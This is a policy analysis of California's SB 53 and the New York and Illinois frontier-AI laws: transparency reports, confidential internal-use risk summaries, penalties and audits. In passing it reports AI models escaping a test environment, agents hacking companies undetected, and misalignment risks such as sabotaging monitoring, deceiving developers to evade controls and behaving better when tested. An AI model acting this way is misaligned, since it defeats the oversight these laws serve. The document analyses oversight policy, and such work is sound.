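A system card or model card that contains this information is enough. The law encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to third parties for use, so a model that stays in-house needs no transparency report. Large developers instead send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A company also has some influence over when a modified model needs a report, because its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

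An episode at Google shows how this could cause disagreement. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the group that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, and later said that further evaluations had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model.

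### What the law leaves out

SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test, method or standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. Companies do not have to publish sample transcripts or bring in an outside evaluator. For the hypothetical biology model, a report could probably meet the requirements in four sentences: "We tested the model's knowledge of hazardous biology under our framework. It scored 38%, below our threshold. One outside firm took part. We also reviewed our safeguards before release." A court might expect more from a "summary", but the statute does not define the word.

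An earlier, stricter draft of the bill would have required large developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The bill passed without that wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists simpler disclosure rules and the removal of proposed yearly audits among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

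Companies can publish much more than the law requires. OpenAI did so in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with a coding model in February 2026. The table compares some of the card's contents with the legal minimum, using the eight facts a reader needs to judge a test result.

| Fact | What SB 53 requires in public | What OpenAI published about GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Score and margin of error | A summary of results | Results for each test, such as 90% on a benchmark of attacks on web applications |
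| Model version | Nothing specific | A "near-final" version for two outside testers; earlier models for the red-teaming campaigns |
| Elicitation | Nothing specific | Tools and settings, including up to 1,000 turns per challenge in one outside test |
| Number of runs, and how many were dropped | Nothing specific | 16 runs per task in two tests and three in another, which left out six of its 40 challenges |
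| Time allowed | Nothing specific | 3,526 hours for two red-teaming campaigns; about ten hours for manual red-teaming by AISI |
| Whether the threshold moved | Any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | A note on how OpenAI interprets its framework |
| Access of outside testers | The extent of their involvement | The names of four outside testers, with varying detail about their access |
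| Sample transcripts | Nothing | Descriptions of several runs |

The scoring rules show why such detail is useful. In a set of simulated network attacks, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. On the web benchmark, it measured the success rate of single attempts to see how consistent the model was. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who saw only the two percentages, 80% and 90%, could easily misread them. SB 53 did not specifically require any of these details, including OpenAI's explanation that it left out the six challenges because of technical problems.

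### False statements and penalties

The main legal check on these documents is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also covers what large developers say about whether they have implemented or complied with their framework. It seems to apply to blog posts and interviews as well, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires.

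There is an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere belief is not enough if the company had no good grounds for it.

Suppose the developer in the biology example publishes "38%, below our threshold" but knows that the second test gave 57%. The statement is true but could still mislead, because it leaves out a result above the threshold. If the company ran both tests under its framework, the transparency report should have summarised both. The company might reply that a single attempt better reflects what most users could do, and a court would have to decide whether omitting the other result was reasonable.

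If the company never ran the second test, there is probably no violation, because it has no higher score to conceal and SB 53 does not require it to test more thoroughly. The ban therefore does more to deter companies from hiding bad results than from testing badly.

The ban also makes voluntary details more credible. If OpenAI had lied about why it left out six challenges, and the lie was material, it could be liable even though it didn't have to mention them. The risk of liability may discourage some companies from publishing such details, since any extra claim could turn out to be false.

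A large developer faces a civil penalty if it makes a banned statement, fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act does not explain how to count violations, such as whether a breach that lasts a month is one violation or 30. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement faces no penalty under this part of the Act.

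The Legislature reduced the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Gallagher cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, of which $1 million would be 0.005%. A single fine of that size would not deter such a company, although the publicity and legal costs of a lawsuit might.

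To enforce SB 53, the Attorney General must first learn of a violation. The law does not provide for routine checks on whether published statements are true, and it has no equivalent of the AI Office's power to demand a company's test documentation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Attorney General has general powers to investigate under other California law, but would need some reason to use them.

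### Redactions

A company may redact its framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later lawsuit. But the company does not need approval for its redactions, and it does not have to send the state the unredacted version, whereas signatories of the EU Code must send theirs to the AI Office. If a company removed the number of discarded runs as a trade secret, a reader would learn at most that it had removed some details of its testing methods.

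The law requires only summaries of tests, so companies may rarely need to redact anything about them. Leaving a detail out of a summary is not obviously a redaction, so the company might not have to justify the omission or keep the full version. OpenAI described part of its GPT-5.3-Codex card as a public summary of an internal report on safeguards, and explained that the internal report contained details unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. The redaction rule requires roughly this kind of explanation, but a company that left out the same details without mentioning them might also comply.

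### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

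In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes a general promise not to deploy a model with High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. To guard against customers misusing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some users to verify their identity. The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

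Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for a model at this level and that the company had released the model without them. The system card gave the allegation some support. OpenAI wrote there that it monitored its staff's use of the model, but asynchronously, not in real time. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use.

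OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that the company's internal experts agreed. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

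Several outside readers rejected this explanation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably". This suggests that the Midas Project's reading was the natural one, but also that a careful reader had some doubt about the text ten months before the release.

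OpenAI based its claim about autonomy on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark, and acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. So even if OpenAI is right about what the framework meant, it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary using tests that might have missed long-range autonomy.

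If the Attorney General took up the case, the first of two main claims would be that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework. The good-faith exception would not cover this claim, because it applies only to statements. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and an honest misreading by OpenAI might only reduce the penalty.

The second possible claim, that OpenAI made misleading statements about its compliance, looks harder to prove. OpenAI disclosed both the disputed wording and the limits of its monitoring in the system card, which is evidence of good faith. The court would still have to find that OpenAI's interpretation was reasonable.

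If the explanation in OpenAI's card materially changed the framework, the company also had 30 days from 5 February to publish a modified version with a justification. OpenAI maintains that the explanation only clarified what the framework already meant, in which case this deadline did not apply. It said it would make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As far as is publicly known, it has not brought a case. OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring. It reported that it monitors its later model Astra for misalignment whenever the model acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This would address much of the concern about monitoring, but it does not settle whether the February release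 broke the law.

### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise. SB 53 may give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could be accused of breaking.

A precise promise makes it easier to see when a company may have broken it. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and that xAI argued the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account", without setting a number, there would have been little to enforce.

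Anthropic's response to SB 53 is more direct evidence. The company already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but does not attach binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary under the EU Code, and the company continues to use the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In a future dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the parties might first have to argue about which document is legally binding.

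SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, so Anthropic still could not lawfully claim to have followed its voluntary policy if it knew that it hadn't. But it could break the policy and admit it without violating SB 53.

Companies also have reasons unrelated to SB 53 to avoid firm commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors that were racing ahead. Holden Karnofsky said the original policy, which he helped design, had created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. This pressure is a problem for any law that relies on companies' tests, because a strict commitment gives a company a motive to find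 that its model falls below the threshold.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that it is a first step and that lawmakers can demand more detail later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The policy analyst Dean Ball has made a similar argument. For example, a rule written in 2025 that required one attempt per question would have locked in a poor test. The Carnegie team that included Ziosi says one choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be, and it expects the evidence companies disclose to inform later policy.

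This reply is reasonable, but the Act doesn't make it easy to demand more. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only the definitions of the models and companies concerned, and no agency can issue rules on what a framework or transparency report must contain. The Attorney General could argue in court that a very vague document is not "compliant", but the word "approaches" would make that difficult. Stricter requirements would probably need a new law, and thin reports may not give lawmakers the evidence they need to improve the rules. The Legislature declared in the Act that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it did not set a standard for how companies report their tests.

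Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, wanted it extended to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI made the request in August 2026, a month after two of its models had escaped a test environment. It proposed that developers monitor such models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity. These changes would make the law stricter, but they would not require companies to reveal more about how they test for dangerous capabilities.

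Gallagher accepts that lawmakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, and suggests a model from accounting. In the United States, a non-profit body of experts writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, so companies do not write the rules for their own accounts. A similar body for AI could specify how many attempts a test should allow or when a company must report discarded runs, and update those rules without waiting for the Legislature.

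## The confidential risk summaries California receives

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report only when they release a model. Large frontier developers must also send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The EU Code has no close equivalent, since its Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market.

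### Why internal use matters

A company can use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help train the next model. Under SB 53, giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so a company can bring in outside testers without having to publish anything.

Some of the catastrophes that SB 53 covers could happen even if a model has no customers. A model could evade its developer's control, or carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, from inside the company's network. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

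Suppose a company starts using a model in-house in February and releases it in August. The public gets its first report in August, and by then Cal OES would probably have received two quarterly summaries. But the first summary might arrive three months after the company started using the model, because the law sets no deadline tied to that date. That is possibly too late for Cal OES to influence the decision to start.

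SB 53 does not define "internal use". The term clearly covers employees' daily work with a model, but it may not cover running a model only in a test environment. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for the law to be extended to models in training or evaluation, which suggests that the company saw a gap there.

### What a summary has to contain

The whole duty is one sentence of SB 53, which requires a large developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, although the state could presumably argue that a very long interval was unreasonable.

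The law does not list what the summary must include. A published transparency report must summarise the results of the assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The sentence on internal use mentions neither, though a summary would have to include the results to be adequate.

A company that made no assessments would have nothing to send. The main safeguard against this is its published framework, which it must follow and which must cover internal use. The quality of its confidential summaries therefore depends partly on how much it promised in that framework.

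A summary that omits the number of trials can leave the size of a risk unclear. Suppose a developer tests whether its in-house coding agent would sabotage the company's monitoring software, then tells Cal OES, "We saw no sabotage in testing and judge the risk to be low." If the developer ran 50 trials, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 5.8%, because an agent with that rate would get through 50 trials without sabotage about 5% of the time (0.942<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.05). If it ran 3,000 trials, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.1%. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would commit about 580 acts of sabotage a day at the first limit and about 10 at the second.

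The developer could truthfully send the same sentence in both cases. Even the lower figure is reliable only if the trials resembled the agent's real work and the agent did not behave better because it recognised that it was being tested.

SB 53's rules on redaction apply only to published documents. A company therefore doesn't have to tell Cal OES what it has left out of a confidential summary, and the law doesn't require it to keep the full assessment for five years. The ban on false or misleading statements seems to cover these summaries. A developer that had seen sabotage and reported none would probably be breaking the law, but Cal OES could not tell from the summary.

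### What Cal OES can do with the summaries

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, inspect a company's records or question its staff. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it can only ask for more information, and the company can refuse. Cal OES also can't require more detailed summaries by regulation, because the Act lets it make regulations only to recognise federal rules as a substitute for California's incident reporting.

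Cal OES has clearer instructions for reports of "critical safety incidents", the serious events that developers must report to it separately.

| | Summaries of internal-use risk | Reports of critical safety incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send them | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Must Cal OES review them? | The Act does not require it | Yes |
| May Cal OES pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, federal government or other state agencies? | The Act does not mention it | Yes |
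| Can the public request them? | No | No |
| Must the annual report cover them? | No | Yes, in anonymised and aggregated form |

The Act's only instruction on handling the summaries is that Cal OES must protect them and limit access to personnel "with a specific need to know". It is unclear whether this includes lawyers working for the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a misleading summary. They seem to have a good reason to read the summaries, but the Legislature left the summaries out of its list of reports that Cal OES may pass on. If that omission means Cal OES can't share them, the Attorney General might need a tip from an employee to learn that a summary was false.

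### Why the summaries are secret

The California Public Records Act gives people a right to request documents from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts the summaries entirely. An exemption generally lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't forbid it to publish the document. Here, however, the need-to-know rule leaves Cal OES little room to publish.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access. The Legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. This is plausible for some details, such as how an agent got around a company's monitoring, which could help an attacker or another model do the same. The danger in publishing the number of trials is harder to see. The exemption covers the whole of every summary, whereas companies may remove from published documents only what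 they need to protect.

The exemption mentions only the reports, so a journalist might still be able to obtain the letters in which companies set their schedules, or a count of the summaries received. The letters would at least show whether a company had switched from quarterly to yearly reporting.

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use. *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill as amended that September, lists the switch to confidential summaries among the late changes. Anthropic supported the amended bill and mentioned the summaries in its letter. Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the information from Cal OES.

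Theft is a real risk because Cal OES could hold descriptions of weaknesses in several leading companies' models. Short summaries reduce that risk but give the state less information. The groups also quoted the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues as a warning against this level of disclosure. In the quoted passage, Bommasani and colleagues advise care with specific vulnerabilities but accept that general details about risks can be public. That seems to support publishing a general summary at least as much as the groups' objection.

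### What the annual report will show

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor. It must cover the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, but it doesn't have to mention the internal-use summaries. Readers may learn how many incidents there were and perhaps how many involved internal use, since companies must state whether an incident involved internal use when they report it. The report doesn't have to show whether every company sent its summaries, what risks the companies found or how they tested for them.

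The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models. If the first annual report lists no incidents, that won't mean nothing went wrong in 2026.

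Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies. If the report described a single case of a model deceiving its developer, people who follow the industry might guess which one. Cal OES may therefore give very little detail. The Act already requires it to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Nothing in the Act seems to stop Cal OES from also reporting how many companies sent summaries and how often. These figures would be unlikely to expose secrets and would let the public see whether companies were meeting the most basic part of the duty.

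### The first year

Companies submit their summaries through an online portal, which also accepts incident reports from developers and the public. On its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES quotes the statutory sentence about the summaries but adds no guidance on what a good summary should contain. There seem to be no public figures on how many summaries it has received. A company that reported every three months from the start of 2026 would have sent about three by October.

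Before the bill passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that Cal OES's new work might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending mostly on staffing. The committee expected the office to "receive" the summaries and "review" the incident reports, the same distinction the Act makes.

Cal OES has since gained some specialist help. The California Council on Science and Technology, which places scientists in state government, appointed two AI science advisers, who started in June 2026 (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*). Only one of them, Michael Chen, works at Cal OES. The other, Justin Norman, works at the Department of Technology.

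Chen's role includes advising on the risks of internal use, such as sabotage by AI agents and the automation of AI research. He previously worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, where he helped review a developer's own report on sabotage risk. Judging these summaries takes very similar skills. But he also advises on incidents and cyber defence, and coordinates with AI staff across the state government.

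If six companies each sent four summaries a year, Cal OES would have 24 to read, which one expert could manage alongside other work. The expert would probably be limited more by a lack of evidence than by a lack of time. They would know to ask whether a developer had run 50 trials or 3,000, but couldn't make the company answer.

### Proposals for checking the summaries

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by a team that included Ziosi and was led by Scott Singer, is meant to guide California as it puts SB 53 into practice. It describes government bodies verifying what companies disclose, but this overstates how much they can verify the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no way to check them beyond reading them and asking questions.

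The team recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and argues that a robust verification system would help policymakers make better decisions. It also wants the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Companies would probably use such systems in-house first, so the confidential summaries could be the state's earliest formal notice of them.

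The confidential summaries would also be easier to check if companies' published frameworks were more detailed, which the team treats as an open choice for California. If a company promised in its framework to run 3,000 trials of a sabotage test every quarter, Cal OES could at least ask why a summary didn't mention them.

Ziosi and colleagues hope that SB 53 will produce evidence for later policy. The confidential summaries are less likely to do this than published reports, because legislators can learn from the summaries only if someone is allowed to tell them what the summaries contain, and the Act doesn't clearly permit that.

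Some people who worked on the Carnegie report now work for organisations that send or receive these documents. Chen, who co-wrote it, later joined Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer, has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI. These moves suggest that few people have this expertise and that companies and the state compete for them. They are not evidence of bias, because according to the report all three finished their work on it before they moved.

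Newsom's September 2026 order asked the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and advise on whether California should require independent verification of the risk assessments that companies file. It also asked about placing outside verifiers in the companies' labs for periodic audits. A verifier with that access could compare a summary with the full assessment and look at the individual trials.

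The agency's recommendations followed in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also call for transparency about automated AI research.

Most of this would need new legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January 2027. The effect on the summaries would depend largely on whether the verifiers had to share their findings with Cal OES or could report only to the company.

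## New York, Illinois and the use of outside audits

Cal OES has to take the companies' confidential summaries mostly on trust. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, but each has added a way to check on companies. New York's law creates an office that can write further reporting rules. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

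### New York's lost rule on test records

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The original text, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, had a stricter rule on test records than any in SB 53. It required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

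Records of the hypothetical biology test would have had to include the questions, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. They might not have included discarded runs, because the rule applied only to tests "used in any assessment".

The original Act did not require companies to give these records to anyone, but the Attorney General could demand a company's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them. The New York State Senate's text of the original bill required the protocol to describe the testing procedure in detail and be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. A March 2025 draft also required independent audits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York*.

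Almost none of this survived the changes that Hochul agreed with the legislature before she signed the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection fits the Act's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" better than it fits the rule on test records, which was fairly specific.

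Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The new version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its only record-keeping rule requires a company to keep for five years whatever it redacts from a published document. The rule does not cover test logs that the company never put in such a document.

The two states' requirements differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The topics are the same, but a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each one, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. One vague sentence about outside testers would therefore be harder to defend in New York. If companies publish a single framework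 for every state, readers outside New York would benefit too.

### The New York office

The new office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Every three months, large developers must send it confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. A company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell Cal OES.

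The New York office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue over misleading ones. California's law leaves this unclear. The public can't request the summaries in either state.

The office's most important power is to adopt regulations to implement the Act. It also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act gives a few examples, such as having companies send their frameworks to the office, but does not limit the office to these. The office could therefore try to require every transparency report to state the model version, the number of attempts and the number of discarded runs, a requirement that no Californian agency can impose.

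A company might challenge such a rule in court, pointing out that the Act only lets the office "consider" extra requirements and that the legislature had just repealed a duty to keep detailed test records. The office could answer that a power to consider requirements would be pointless if it could never impose them. The office's argument seems stronger, but the wording is open to dispute.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The statement doesn't cover testing, but the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will know which companies accept that the law covers them. Developers share the cost of the office's work proportionately, and can be fined $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false.

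The Act gives the office no express power to inspect a company's test logs. If officials doubt a summary, they can ask questions, write a rule or refer the matter to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act borrows many of its core duties from California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the significant new requirement.

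The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later. Transparency reports are due from 2027 and must have the same contents as in California. Large developers must also provide their test summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. Researchers could then collect scores from many reports automatically, but they still couldn't tell from a score of "38%" alone how many attempts the model had.

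Each year, the auditor must check whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Section 10 also bans false or misleading statements, so the auditor has to consider whether the company's published account of its tests was accurate, as well as whether it published one.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may insist that the auditor read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must contain:

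- a judgment on whether the company has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make people follow the rules;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed;
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

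The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Even if they ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

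A company that is not audited faces the same maximum penalties as in New York. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but the conduct it describes may be. Audits will therefore give the Illinois Attorney General a regular source of leads that California's Attorney General lacks.

The Act also lets companies comply by following federal rules that Illinois has designated as a substitute. Illinois can designate federal rules only if they require independent audits about as strict as the Act's.

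| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Can the Attorney General see them? | Unclear | Yes, if the office sends them | Apparently, with a need to know |
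| Can an agency add requirements for test reports? | No | Probably | No such power stated |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How an auditor could check a safety test

The Illinois Act largely leaves the method to the auditor. Suppose the developer in the biology example promises in its framework to run the 200-question test before every release. It will use the version of the model without safeguards, with a search tool and ten attempts per question, and will add safeguards if the score is above 50%. Its transparency report then says that the model scored 38%, "below our threshold". An auditor could check this in seven steps:

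1. **List the promises.** The framework commits the company to a particular test, model version, set of tools, number of attempts and threshold, and to running the test before release.
2. **Find out whether the company ran the test.** The auditor looks for logs and compares their dates with the record of the decision to release.
3. **Identify the model.** The logs should name the version tested. If the company trained the model further after the test, the auditor checks whether the framework called for a retest.
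4. **Count the runs.** The auditor compares the saved results with other records, such as those of the computing jobs that staff started. If there were nine jobs but only six results, the auditor asks about the other three and reads whatever logs remain.
5. **Recalculate the score.** The transcripts confirm the 38%, but they also show that the model had one attempt per question and no tools, contrary to the framework.
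6. **Trace the threshold.** Dated drafts and messages show whether it was 50% before anyone knew the results.
7. **Compare the records with the published report.** The auditor finds a second test in the logs, with the search tool and ten attempts, in which the model scored 57%. The company left this result out of its report and did not add the safeguards it had promised.

The auditor would then report at least two material deviations, the missing safeguards and the misleading account of the tests.

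Counting the runs is especially valuable because it uses records that the company kept for other purposes. An employee who deletes an awkward result may not think to delete the record of the computing job, or may be unable to. But the Illinois Act doesn't require companies to keep their test logs, only the audit report and any material they redact. Because audits are yearly, many months could pass between a test and the auditor's visit. If the logs were gone by then, the auditor could do little more than report that they were missing.

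Auditors often check a sample of records instead of all of them, which could be risky here. Suppose a company makes 60 claims about its tests and three are false. An auditor who picks ten claims at random has about a 43% chance of including at least one false claim (1 − (50 × 49 × 48)/(60 × 59 × 58)). If the auditor picks 30, the chance is about 88%. Sixty claims are few enough that an auditor could check every one, or at least every one that affected the decision to release.

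As in California, a company has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, and a vague framework would give the auditor little to check. Compulsory audits may give companies more reason to be vague, because they will be paying someone to look for broken promises. An auditor can counter this to some extent, since it must assess the company's controls in its report and may recommend improvements where it finds deviations. It could also say publicly that a framework was too vague to audit.

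### Audits compared with new tests

A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised and described it honestly. The outside evaluators that the EU Code requires for some models run new tests to try to find out what those models can do.

Either approach can miss a problem that the other would catch. If the framework had allowed one attempt and no tools, the company would have complied when it reported 38%, and the audit would have found nothing wrong. Only an evaluator with better methods would have discovered that the model could reach 57%. An evaluator who repeated the simpler test and also got 38% could not have known that the company had discarded three runs.

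The Illinois Act does not require the auditor to run any tests, or clearly entitle it to use the model. A company that passes its audit may still have tested its model badly. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the Act as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems", but the auditor mainly checks the company's compliance.

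### California's two auditor laws

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. Neither law requires AI developers to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

The first law creates a category of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The criteria must take account of technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. An organisation may charge the company market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo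 an audit to operate in California.

SB 813 may still encourage voluntary audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The company could use the audit to argue that it had been careful, but a court could still find against it. An audit report that criticised the company's testing could also help the person suing.

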